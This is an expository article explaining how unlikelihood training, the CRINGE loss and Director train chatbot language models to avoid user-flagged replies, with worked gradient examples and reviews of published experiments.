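# Training chatbots away from flagged replies: unlikelihood, the CRINGE loss and Director

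## What is a negative example, and how can a language model be trained on one?

Developers train a chatbot's language model to predict text that people have written, which teaches it to imitate that text. They can also train it on negative examples, which are replies that someone has marked as bad, so that it becomes less likely to produce them. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory (later Meta AI) and several universities developed three ways of doing this: unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each flagged word; the CRINGE loss, which contrasts each flagged word with an alternative from the model itself; and Director, which adds a second output layer to score candidate words during generation.

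A typical bad reply comes from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. A user said they were going to bed and wished the bot good night. The bot thanked them, said "I've been trying to get into sci fi" and added that good books were hard to find. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the exchange along with the user's complaint that the bot could have said good night, or something like it.

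The conversation so far and that reply together make a negative example, which pairs a context with a reply that the model should not give in it. A positive example pairs a context with a reply that the model should learn to give. The context matters because the remark about science fiction would have been a good answer to someone who had asked about books.

### Likelihood training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits s into probabilities p:

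pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every probability positive and the division makes them add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change them.

A small example will serve here and in the next three sections. A user writes "My dog died yesterday", and the model has begun its reply with "That is". Suppose that only five tokens could come next:

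| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| sad | 1.79 | 0.30 |
| hard | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| awful | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| one remaining token | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The most probable token is the worst one, and "funny" is the token that the user flags.

Likelihood training, the standard method, lowers the loss −log p for each token of a human-written text, where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the tokens before it. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the human text were "That is sad", the loss on the last token would be −log 0.30, or about 1.20. A training step would then push the logit of "sad" up in proportion to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and push every other logit down in proportion to its own probability (0.40 for "funny"). The push on "sad" shrinks as the word becomes more probable, so the process slows down by itself.

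Training on the flagged reply with the same procedure raises the probability of "funny" instead, so a developer can only leave bad replies out. As Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) note in *DIRECTOR*, standard training cannot use negative examples even when people have already labelled them.

Leaving the reply out of training avoids making things worse, but the 0.40 probability of "funny" then falls only if other training text happens to supply a better word in a similar context. Ordinary text may supply a worse one. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) notes, for example, that people on the internet often answer a toxic remark with another, and that models trained on their conversations tend to do the same.

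### The trouble with reversing the loss

An obvious remedy is to flip the sign and minimise log p for the flagged token, but this gives training a loss with no lower bound. Cutting the probability of "funny" from 0.40 to 0.04 lowers the reversed loss by 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. Cutting it from 0.04 to 0.004 lowers the loss by another 2.30, as does every further division by ten. The first cut is the one the user wanted. Hardly anyone would notice the third, but it lowers the loss just as much, so training can keep reducing the probability even when this damages everything else the model does.

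The push on the logit has the same defect. The reversed loss pushes the flagged logit down in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.60 at the start, 0.96 once the probability of "funny" has dropped to 0.04, and close to 1 from then on. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, describe this as a feedback loop running the wrong way. Each fall in probability strengthens the next push, whereas success weakens it in likelihood training, and this continues until the model collapses.

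*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports such a collapse. The researchers were trying to make a model forget memorised biographies of fictitious authors. This is a different task from improving a chatbot, but it uses the same reversed loss. When they used that loss alone, the model's performance on other material quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish. Even the forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse.

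It also matters where the removed probability goes. Suppose "funny" has practically reached zero and the other four tokens have kept their proportions, so that they stand at 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. Another reversed step raises each of their logits in proportion to its own probability, which favours "sad". After a step of size 1 they stand at about 0.58, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.06. "Hard" and "awful" have lost ground although nobody objected to them. (Real training changes parameters that all the tokens share, so these figures only illustrate the direction.)

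*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger the less probable the penalised output already is. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a bare softmax simulation, so it does not depend on anything specific to language.

### An early attempt in dialogue

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) applied the reversed update to chatbots built on small recurrent networks, an older design. The researchers wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", searched for inputs that made a model likely to produce them, and trained the model to make those sentences less likely.

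To keep the loss from diverging, training paired every negative step with an ordinary likelihood step on a good example, and stopped the negative steps for a sentence once its probability no longer met the criterion for a hit.

This worked fairly well. With a model trained on Ubuntu technical-support chats, the search first succeeded for 16.4% of the listed sentences, and for none after training on the negative examples. On a second list of similar sentences not used in that training, the success rate fell from 12.6% to 2%. The transfer was weaker on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, where the rate on the second list fell from 27.6% to 13.4%. Both models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

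### Which tokens were bad?

He and Glass also ran into a problem that all the later methods share. Words that were common in the malicious list, such as "you" and "are", became less likely in ordinary text as well. They exempted the most frequent words by hand, so that for "i hate you" training lowered the probability of only "hate".

A second experiment was meant to discourage overused replies such as "I don't know", but it also made the model produce long, ungrammatical replies that it apparently couldn't end. This happened because every negative example ended with the marker that closes a sentence, so training penalised that marker repeatedly. Reducing the penalty on the marker to a tenth helped, but removing the penalty altogether produced extremely short replies.

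The assignment problem is that a flag covers a whole reply, while training acts on individual tokens, most of which are harmless. In the running example, "That" and "is" are harmless tokens in the flagged reply, and the example avoids the problem by treating only "funny" as flagged. The reply about science fiction is a harder case because the problem is its choice of subject, and no single word in it is objectionable.

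In one illustration from Shi and colleagues, the bot says that it likes watermelons too and then asks about the singer Harry Styles. The corrected reply keeps the mention of watermelons and leaves out the singer. Across their data, 28.4% of the tokens in bad replies also occurred in the human correction, and most of these were content words rather than punctuation or words like "the". The true share of harmless tokens is probably higher, because a harmless word can be missing from a particular correction.

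People could mark the offending words, and Arora and colleagues allow for labels on single tokens as well as on whole replies. But that is a lot to ask of someone who has just pressed a thumbs-down button. Deciding which words to penalize is still a problem with newer models. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the standard unlikelihood penalty is strongest on the tokens a model is most confident about, and that these are probably prepositions, punctuation and fixed phrases.

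### From a complaint to a label

The three methods need a label of either good or bad, but people's complaints are more varied. In BlenderBot 3's interface, a thumbs down opened a list of reasons, followed by a box for free text.

A thumbs down needs no conversion, and a chosen reason needs very little. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, counted 55,798 replies that users had marked as nonsensical, off topic, inappropriate or bad in some other way, roughly 2% of the bot's messages over three and a half months. Only 2,272 of them carried the reason "inappropriate". When the team trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a reply good or bad, all four reasons counted simply as bad. The conversion therefore throws information away: an insult and a clumsy change of subject get the same label.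 (Whether other people would agree with a given flag is a separate matter, for a later section.)

Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) used a different menu in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*. Paid workers could say that the bot needed a better search query, better use of its search results or some other improvement, or that there was no issue. A reply counted as good only if the worker reported no issue.

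A written complaint takes more work to turn into a label, because a model has to interpret it. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier on the context, the bot's reply and the person's next message. On conversations with paid workers, who were told to explain every bad reply, including the next message raised accuracy (averaged over good and bad replies) from about 75% to about 95%. The classifier wasn't trained on conversations with real BlenderBot 3 users, who didn't have to explain their complaints. On those, including the next message raised accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. So this method looks dependable when people routinely make explicit complaints, but rather poor with real users, where a developer would most want it.

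### Measuring the result

Many of the experiments in later sections use the BlenderBot family of chatbots. The first version appears mainly with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The second, with 2.7 billion, added internet search. Shuster, Xu and colleagues released the third in sizes of 3, 30 and 175 billion parameters (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

Perplexity is one of three automatic measures that recur in these experiments. It is the exponential of the average likelihood loss per token on a reference text, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts what a person wrote, and a model that predicts well can still write badly. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model trained in the standard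 way continue texts by always choosing the most probable token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

F1 compares the model's reply with a reference reply written by a person. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's reply. This rewards common words whether or not they make sense. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) reports that always answering "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6 on the test set of a 2018 chatbot competition, higher than every model entered, and 20.5 on the validation set. Arora et al. and Adolphs et al. both use F1 on the competition's dataset to check that safer or more consistent models can still hold a conversation, and their scores all lie between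 15 and 19. A steady F1 is therefore weak evidence that the replies are good, though a drop may well be a warning.

Classifier accuracy is the share of a model's replies that a separately trained classifier labels as safe, or as consistent with what the model said earlier. The classifier's errors carry over into this measure, and the problem is worse when the same classifier was also used in training. In the repeated-training version of the CRINGE safety experiments, one classifier labelled the model's own replies for use as new training examples and then scored the finished model, so a high score partly reflects how closely the model has come to match that classifier. When Adolphs and colleagues reran the safety test with an unrelated toxicity detector, the CRINGE models still performed strongly.

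## How does unlikelihood training lower the probability of a flagged token?

Unlikelihood training replaces the reversed loss, log p, with a penalty that shrinks as the flagged token becomes less probable. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves. At first it penalised repeated tokens, which a program could find, and later that year it was used to penalise replies labelled as bad.

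For one flagged token with probability p, the unlikelihood loss is

L = −log(1 − p)

Since 1 − p is the probability that the model picks some other token, this is the ordinary likelihood loss for the event "anything but this token". Its minimum is 0, when p is 0. In the running example, "funny" starts at a probability of 0.40 and contributes a loss of 0.51. Cutting its probability to 0.04 lowers the loss to 0.04, and a further cut to 0.004 lowers the loss by less than 0.04 more. Both cuts lowered the reversed loss by the same amount.

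### Combining the penalty with likelihood training

The unlikelihood loss contains no information about what the model should write instead, so Welleck and colleagues added it to the likelihood loss:

L = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the negative candidates c, the tokens the model should avoid at that position. The weight α sets how strongly the loss penalizes the probability the model gives them. Setting α to 0 gives standard training, while a very large α raises perplexity.

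In the original token-level form, the candidates at each position were all the words that had already occurred in the passage, except the correct next word. This rule needs no human labels, but it is blunt. A word like "the" has nearly always occurred before, so training penalises it wherever it isn't the correct next word. This was partly intended, since models trained in the standard way overuse common words. On one set of held-out text, the most probable next words from such a model included about 11,600 different words, while the human text contained 18,900.

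### The push on each logit

Training changes the probabilities by changing the logits, so the penalty's effect depends on the derivative of L with respect to each logit. The chain rule splits this derivative into two parts.

The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Under the softmax, p changes at the rate p(1 − p) when the flagged token's own logit changes, and at the rate −p·pⱼ when the logit of another token j changes. Multiplying the parts gives

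- for the flagged token: p
- for any other token j: −pⱼ · p/(1 − p)

Training moves each logit against its derivative. It therefore lowers the flagged token's logit in proportion to p, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability times p/(1 − p), the odds of the flagged token.

The reversed loss pushes the flagged logit down by 1 − p and every other logit up by pⱼ. Multiplying those pushes by the odds p/(1 − p) gives the unlikelihood pushes, so the two losses move the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength. They are equally strong when the flagged token's probability p is 0.5, but the unlikelihood push is 24 times weaker at 0.04 and 249 times weaker at 0.004. This removes the runaway feedback. The squeezing effect remains, but it is much weaker by the time it would do the most harm.

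### One step on the running example

With "funny" at 0.40, the odds are 0.40/0.60, or two thirds. A step of size 1 gives the following:

| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.28 |
| sad | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.38 |
| hard | 0.15 | +0.10 | 0.17 |
| awful | 0.10 | +0.07 | 0.11 |
| one remaining token | 0.05 | +0.03 | 0.05 |

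(The last column adds up to 0.99 because of rounding.) The probability of "funny" falls by 0.12, and about two thirds of that goes to "sad", although "sad" had only half of the probability outside "funny". Two more steps of the same size lower "funny" to 0.21 and then to 0.17, so the drops get smaller as the push weakens.

This result is good because "sad" is a good word here. If the second most probable token had been "hilarious", the same arithmetic would have raised "hilarious" from 0.30 to 0.38. The penalty moves probability towards whatever tokens the model already favoured, and the flag contains no information about whether those tokens are good.

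The effect of one step may not predict the effect of a whole training run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tracked whether negative updates kept moving models towards the replies they gave after training. The updates did so when training used only negative examples. When training mixed negative and positive examples, the effect depended on the method and the stage of training, and the negative updates sometimes worked against those replies. The experiments used newer losses than −log(1 − p), but the same caution applies to any mixture of the two kinds of update.

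Suppose a human text gives "sad" as the correct word in the same context, and α is 1. One training step on both losses raises the logit of "sad" by 0.90 and lowers that of "funny" by 0.80, which brings their probabilities to 0.61 and 0.15. Likelihood training alone would have brought them to 0.53 and 0.24. Likelihood training alone lowers "funny" more than the unlikelihood penalty alone does, because it raises "sad" much more.

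So the penalty should matter most where the training data has no good reply to the same context, or where the model hasn't yet learned from one. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence from a different task, translating sentences into a formal notation. A program identified next tokens that would break the notation's rules, and the unlikelihood loss penalised them. With 600 training examples, likelihood training alone cut the total probability of such tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training. Adding the penalty made early learning faster, but its effect on the final test score ranged from −4.15 to +5.01 points over five runs, averaging +0.74, so these runs don't clearly show a lasting benefit.

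### When the model is certain of the flagged token

As p approaches 1, the loss grows without limit. It is 4.6 at a probability of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. It would be natural to expect the gradient to explode too, but it doesn't. The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − p, so their upward pushes add up to

(1 − p) · p/(1 − p) = p

Adding the downward push of p on the flagged token gives a total of 2p, which cannot exceed 2. Zhang states the same result for a set of penalised tokens. If their combined probability is m and the loss is −log(1 − m), the sizes of the pushes add up to 2m.

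The total push on the other tokens stays bounded even as p approaches 1, contrary to an argument in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026). In that paper, Mu, Zeng and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to mathematics problems and, in wrong solutions, penalised every token that the model rated as highly probable. They set α to just 0.0001 because they argued that the pushes on the other tokens would explode, since the factor p/(1 − p) reaches 99 when p is 0.99 and approaches infinity after that. The factor does grow this way, but when p is 0.99 all the other tokens share a probability of 0.01, so the pushes on them add up to only 99 × 0.01 = 0.99.

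A small α may still have been the right choice. In tests on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model solved 35.4% of the problems with α at 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. A more likely explanation is that most tokens in a confidently written wrong solution, even harmless ones, have probabilities near 1, so each receives nearly the maximum push of 2. Likelihood training on an equally confident correct solution produces almost no push, because there the total is 2(1 − p). With equal weights, the penalty would therefore far outweigh the likelihood training.

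The diverging loss causes a practical problem because a computer may round p to exactly 1, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. *Pivot-SD* (2026), which applies the loss to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, avoids this by keeping p slightly below 1. It also penalises only selected tokens in a wrong answer, since the rest may contain valid syntax and correct algebra.

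*Negative Self-Distillation* changes the loss itself by passing −log(1 − p) through a sigmoid function, which gives 1/(2 − p), a value between 0.5 and 1. The gradient on the flagged logit becomes p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which is greatest when p is two thirds and approaches zero as p approaches 1. This protects commas and spaces, but it also leaves a bad word's probability almost unchanged when the model is nearly certain of that word. A second safeguard compares each token's probability under an ordinary prompt with its probability under a prompt that encourages careless reasoning, and penalises only tokens that the careless prompt makes more probable.

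### Penalising the model's own text

The token-level form has a weakness that changing α cannot fix. All its contexts come from human text, and people rarely write "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese". When a model generates text, each word becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can end up with contexts that its training text never covered.

Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level form. The model reads 50 words of a human text and writes the next 100, always choosing the most probable word. A program then marks each word that belongs to a run of words repeated from earlier in the text. Training applies the penalty −log(1 − p) only to the marked words, in the context of the model's own continuation. About half of the updates use this penalty, and the rest use the model's original training loss so that it keeps learning from human text.

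Despite its name, the sequence-level form still penalises one token at a time, but it applies the penalty to text the model generated. A flagged chatbot reply is also the model's own text, except that a person has marked it, usually as a whole.

The sequence-level stage ran for only 1,500 updates, compared with up to 150,000 for the original training, but each of its penalty updates is slow because the model must write text first.

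### The Wikitext-103 experiment

The main test used Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. The researchers measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences, or 4-grams, in each 100-word continuation that were duplicates. They generated the continuations with greedy search, which picks the most probable word each time, and with beam search, which here kept the ten most probable partial continuations at each step.

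| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy search | Repeated 4-grams, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.442 | 0.523 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 0.336 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.137 | 0.019 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 |

Human text scored 0.006. The paper reports a 97% reduction, from 0.442 to 0.013, but the first score used greedy search before unlikelihood training and the second used beam search after it. With beam search both times, the reduction is slightly larger, from 0.523 to 0.013. With greedy search both times, it is 87%, from 0.442 to 0.058. Perplexity stayed between 25.4 and 26.9 for all four models.

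Most of the gain came from penalising the model's own text. A side experiment suggests that the exact choice of words to penalise mattered less than one might think. The researchers penalised a random 10% of the words the model generated, rather than the repeats, and this still reduced repeated 4-grams on the validation text from 0.429 to 0.253 under greedy search. Presumably a model that mostly repeats itself will have its repeats penalised often enough by chance. Penalising 90% of the words gave no improvement under greedy search (0.434), so much of the text does need to go unpenalised.

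The researchers also asked crowdworkers which of two continuations of the same passage was more natural. The model trained with both forms of unlikelihood beat the likelihood model in 82% of 50 comparisons. The model trained with only the token-level form won 57% of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

Two simpler methods leave the training unchanged and alter how the model picks words. Nucleus sampling draws the next word at random from the most probable ones, and beam blocking forbids any 4-gram from occurring twice. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model to these methods in 59% and 60% of comparisons, but neither result was statistically significant. Other language researchers, who weren't told which model was which, preferred it in 83% of 36 comparisons and 74% of 34. The claim that unlikelihood beats the simpler methods therefore depends on 70 judgements by specialists.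 Human text still beat the best unlikelihood model's text in 46 of 72 comparisons.

Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, reran the sequence-level procedure with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With greedy search, the proportion of repeated 4-grams was 0.056 for the small version and 0.024 for the medium one. They lowered both figures further by adding reinforcement learning that rewarded continuations with few repeats.

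They tried a reward because negative candidates can be difficult to construct, for example when a developer has only a classifier's toxicity score for a whole passage.

### From automatic candidates to labelled replies

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to chatbots. They began with candidates that a program could still find: words copied from the conversation, words repeated within a reply, and words that the model used more often than people do. They weighted each overused token more heavily in the loss the further the model's usage exceeded human usage. On a dataset of long answers to questions, penalising repeats within an answer cut the share of repeated word sequences from 0.617 to 0.055.

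Contradictions can't be found by simple counting, so the researchers used labelled pairs of sentences from Dialogue NLI, a dataset made from conversations between people who had each been assigned a short personal description. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.) Each pair has one of three labels. If someone has said that they don't like running, "I despise running" is entailed, "I love running" is a contradiction, and an unrelated remark is neutral.

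Each sentence pair became a positive or negative example, with the first sentence as the context and the second as the reply. Likelihood training used about 310,000 entailed or neutral replies as positive examples. The negative examples were 110,000 contradictions, and training applied the unlikelihood loss to every token of these replies.

Penalising every token in a negative example raises the assignment problem, since words like "I" and "love" are harmless. The dataset probably reduces this problem, because the same words are common in the positive examples, where likelihood training raises their probability again. Much of the remaining reduction should therefore fall on the words that distinguish the negative examples from the positive ones. Flags from chatbot users don't come with such a well-matched set of good replies.

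For the main test, the model didn't write anything. The researchers gave it a context and a ready-made reply and computed the reply's perplexity:

| Reply | Perplexity, likelihood only | Perplexity, with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Entailed, matched by meaning only | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | 12.5 | 248.9 |

Before unlikelihood training, contradictions were much more probable than neutral replies. Li and colleagues attributed this to the model's inability to judge coherence and to shared words, since a contradiction usually repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. After training, the geometric mean probability per token (the inverse of perplexity) fell from 0.08 to about 0.004 for contradictions. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

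Given a neutral reply and a contradiction, the likelihood model assigned the neutral reply a lower perplexity in 18% of cases, far below the 50% expected by chance. With unlikelihood training, the figure was 78%. When the contradiction was compared with an entailed reply from the same conversation, the model favored the entailed reply in 72% of cases before unlikelihood training and 96% after.

A few examples indicate that the model had learned something about the relation between the sentences, not merely that certain sentences were bad. After a speaker said they did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9. After a speaker said they did like it, the perplexity of the same reply fell from 26.2 to 3.1. Perplexity rose less for a subtler contradiction. After a speaker said they had worked in real estate for 12 years, the perplexity of a near copy of that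 sentence, with "fifteen" in place of "12", rose from 3.1 to only 17.6.

The results were also weaker when the context was a full conversation. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model chose neutral replies over contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. A full conversation is closer to what a chatbot faces, so these figures matter more than the stronger ones from single sentences.

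### Does the model stop contradicting itself?

A lower probability for a given contradiction doesn't show that the model has become less likely to express the same contradiction in other words, because the test covers only the sentences somebody wrote down. "I love running" contradicts a stated dislike of running, but so do "I jog every morning" and "I'm training for a marathon". If training makes "I love running" improbable, the gradient moves the freed probability to whatever the model already favoured, which may be one of the other contradictions. Training on many examples may well lower the probability of all of them together, but scoring prewritten sentences can't establish that it has.

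Choosing between two replies is also easier than writing one. When the model generates text, it isn't limited to the neutral and contradictory replies in the test, and a third reply that nobody scored may be more probable than either. Some of the contradictions in the test may also be sentences the model would never have produced, in which case making them less probable doesn't change what users see.

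Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, tested generated replies directly. They set up conversations in which the chatbot had supposedly just said, for example, that it was in North Carolina, and the user then asked a yes-or-no question about it ("Aren't you in South Carolina?"). The chatbot, a version of BlenderBot with about 3 billion parameters, produced its ten best replies by beam search, and a classifier judged whether each meant yes or no.

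The fairest comparison is between models that had the same further training with and without the penalty. One measure was the share of questions for which at least one of the ten replies was consistent. The other was the average share of consistent replies within those lists. Multiplying the two gives the share of consistent replies overall:

| Penalty weight | Consistent replies, correct answer yes | Consistent replies, correct answer no |
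|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 41% | 76% |
| α = 1 | 87% | 84% |
| α = 10 | 88% | 91% |

Unlikelihood training reduced contradictions in text that the model wrote itself, and by a lot where the right answer was yes. But it also raised the share of questions for which all ten of the model's replies contradicted the earlier statement, from almost none to between 6% and 10%, depending on α and the type of question. A developer who planned to filter out contradictions afterwards would have no replies left to choose from for those questions.

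The penalty may have made the ten replies agree with each other more, so that nearly all of them are right or nearly all are wrong on a given question. Sato and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions, where there are few ways to go wrong, so their results don't show how often a model contradicts itself in free conversation.

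## How does the CRINGE loss set a flagged token against the model's own alternatives?

The unlikelihood penalty lowers a flagged token and lets every other token in the vocabulary gain. The CRINGE loss picks a single token to gain. It lowers the flagged token's logit and raises the logit of one alternative by the same amount. Nobody has told the developer what the reply should have been, so the alternative comes from the model's own top predictions. (The name is short for "contrastive iterative negative generation".)

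### A loss that needs the correct word

The idea grew out of a loss against repetition. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, pointed out that likelihood training already compares tokens with each other. If s⁺ is the logit of the correct next token, the likelihood loss −log p is the same thing as

log(1 + Σ exp(sⱼ − s⁺))

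where the sum runs over every other token j in the vocabulary. The loss is small when the correct logit stands well above all the others. But tens of thousands of tokens enter the sum on the same terms, so training makes no special effort against the few that the model is likely to repeat by mistake.

Their contrastive token loss uses the same formula but sums over fewer tokens. In the main experiment, the sum covered only the 60 tokens before the current position, excluding the correct token, and a token that occurred twice was counted twice. They added this loss to the ordinary likelihood loss and trained the small version of GPT-2 further on Wikitext-103.

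With greedy search, 50.9% of the 4-grams in the model's continuations were repeats after likelihood training alone, compared with 14.4% after both forms of unlikelihood training and 0.8% after training with the contrastive token loss. In human text, 1.1% were repeats. The contrastive loss raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.7 on long passages, but from 26.0 to 64.0 on passages of 50 tokens, where unlikelihood training raised it to 27.4. After the researchers removed pairs with heavy repetition, crowdworkers preferred the contrastive continuation 48% of the time and the unlikelihood one 43%, which isn't a significant difference. There is therefore little sign that the contrastive loss improved the writing beyond reducing repetition.

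Unlikelihood training used a lower learning rate in this comparison because at a higher one the model produced gibberish, including long runs of the word "blind". Jiang and colleagues found that the penalty had left the model's predictions uncertain for nearly every later word, so the top token was only slightly more probable than the next.

Besides raising all other tokens indiscriminately, the unlikelihood gradient has a second weakness when training penalises several tokens at the same position. Suppose two penalised tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10. The second token's own penalty pushes its logit down by 0.10, but the first token's penalty pushes it up by 0.10 × 0.60/0.40 = 0.15, so training raises the logit of a token it was supposed to suppress. This problem doesn't arise with a flagged chatbot reply, which has only one flagged token at each position.

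The contrastive token loss can't be used directly on flagged replies, though, because it requires the correct token at every position. Human text supplies that token, whereas a flagged reply supplies only the wrong one. Arora and colleagues wrote that they saw no easy way to adapt the method to replies labelled good or bad.

### Sampling an alternative

Adolphs and colleagues removed the need for a correct token by letting the model propose one. For each token of a flagged reply, training does the following:

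1. The model reads the conversation and the flagged reply up to that point, and computes a logit for every token that could come next.
2. The program takes the k tokens with the highest logits, skipping the flagged token if it is among them.
3. It applies the softmax to those k logits alone and draws one token at random according to the resulting probabilities.
4. It computes the loss from two logits, s⁻ for the flagged token and s⁺ for the token it drew:

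L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

The CRINGE loss is the contrastive token loss with one negative token and a sampled token in place of the correct one. The model still trains on positive examples with the likelihood loss, and the total loss is the likelihood loss plus α times the CRINGE loss.

The researchers set k to 5 in all their experiments. They tried penalty weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 when training models to avoid toxic or contradictory replies, and used 0.5 for general conversation. Their published code has a default k of 1, which would always choose the model's best alternative. A larger k spreads the gains over more words, but includes lower-ranked words that are more likely to be poor.

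The CRINGE loss doesn't require the model to generate text during a training step, because processing the flagged reply already produces the logits it uses. It also leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

### A push on two logits

Write d for the difference s⁻ − s⁺. The derivative of log(1 + exp(d)) with respect to d is exp(d)/(1 + exp(d)). Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(s⁺) gives exp(s⁻)/(exp(s⁻) + exp(s⁺)), and dividing both by the full softmax sum turns the exponentials into probabilities:

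g = p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺)

The derivative of the loss is g for the flagged token's logit, −g for the alternative's logit and 0 for every other logit. Here g is the flagged token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, so g is one half when they are equally probable, close to 1 when the flagged token is much more probable, and close to 0 when it is much less probable.

In the running example, "funny" has a probability of 0.40. The example has only four other tokens, so all of them are available as alternatives, and "sad" is the most likely draw, with a chance of 0.30/0.60, or one half. If the program draws "sad", then g is 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. A step of size 1 has this effect:

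| Next token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.40 | −0.57 | 0.21 |
| sad | 0.30 | +0.57 | 0.50 |
| hard | 0.15 | 0 | 0.14 |
| awful | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| one remaining token | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column again adds up to 0.99 because of rounding. The probabilities of "hard" and "awful" change a little even though their logits don't, because the softmax divides everything by a new total, but their ratio stays the same. An unlikelihood step of the same size left "funny" at 0.28 and "sad" at 0.38.

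If the program had drawn "awful" instead, g would have been 0.80. "Funny" would have dropped to 0.20 and "awful" would have risen to 0.25, with "sad" at 0.33. "Funny" ends at 0.20 or 0.21 whichever of the four tokens is drawn, so the draw mostly determines which word benefits.

### How it differs from unlikelihood

Unlikelihood pushes the flagged logit down by p⁻. CRINGE pushes it down by p⁻/(p⁻ + p⁺), which is at least as large because the two tokens' probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

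| Flagged token | Alternative | Unlikelihood push | CRINGE push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The two losses nearly agree in the top row, where the model gives the flagged token a probability close to 1. They differ most in the third row, where CRINGE pushes ten times as hard. This case is probably common in conversation, because a reply can go in many directions at its start or wherever it changes subject, and even the most likely next token may then have a probability of only 0.05. The bot that answered "good night" with a remark about science fiction may never have given any single word of that remark a high probability. Unlikelihood would barely lower the probability of such words, while CRINGE would keep pushing each one down until it was much less likely than the alternative.

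When the vocabulary has only two tokens, the CRINGE loss and the unlikelihood loss are identical. The unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p⁻) is then −log p⁺, because 1 − p⁻ is p⁺. The CRINGE loss equals −log(p⁺/(p⁺ + p⁻)), which is also −log p⁺ because the two probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore think of the CRINGE loss as the unlikelihood loss computed as if the flagged token and the sampled one were the only choices.

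The push shrinks toward zero as the flagged token becomes improbable, as it does with unlikelihood. The sizes of the CRINGE pushes add up to 2g, which stays below 2. The CRINGE loss also avoids the rounding problem that unlikelihood has when the model is nearly certain of the flagged token, because CRINGE uses the difference between two logits directly.

The pushes differ so much in size that a penalty weight α of 1 doesn't have the same effect in both losses. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning α separately for each, as Adolphs and colleagues did.

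CRINGE, like unlikelihood, raises the logits of alternatives more if the model already considered them more probable, so the claim that it controls where the probability goes needs some qualification. Averaged over many draws in the running example, CRINGE raises the logit of "sad" by 0.29 per step, "hard" by 0.18, "awful" by 0.13 and the remaining token by 0.07. Unlikelihood raises them by 0.20, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03. If anything, CRINGE spreads the increases slightly more evenly.

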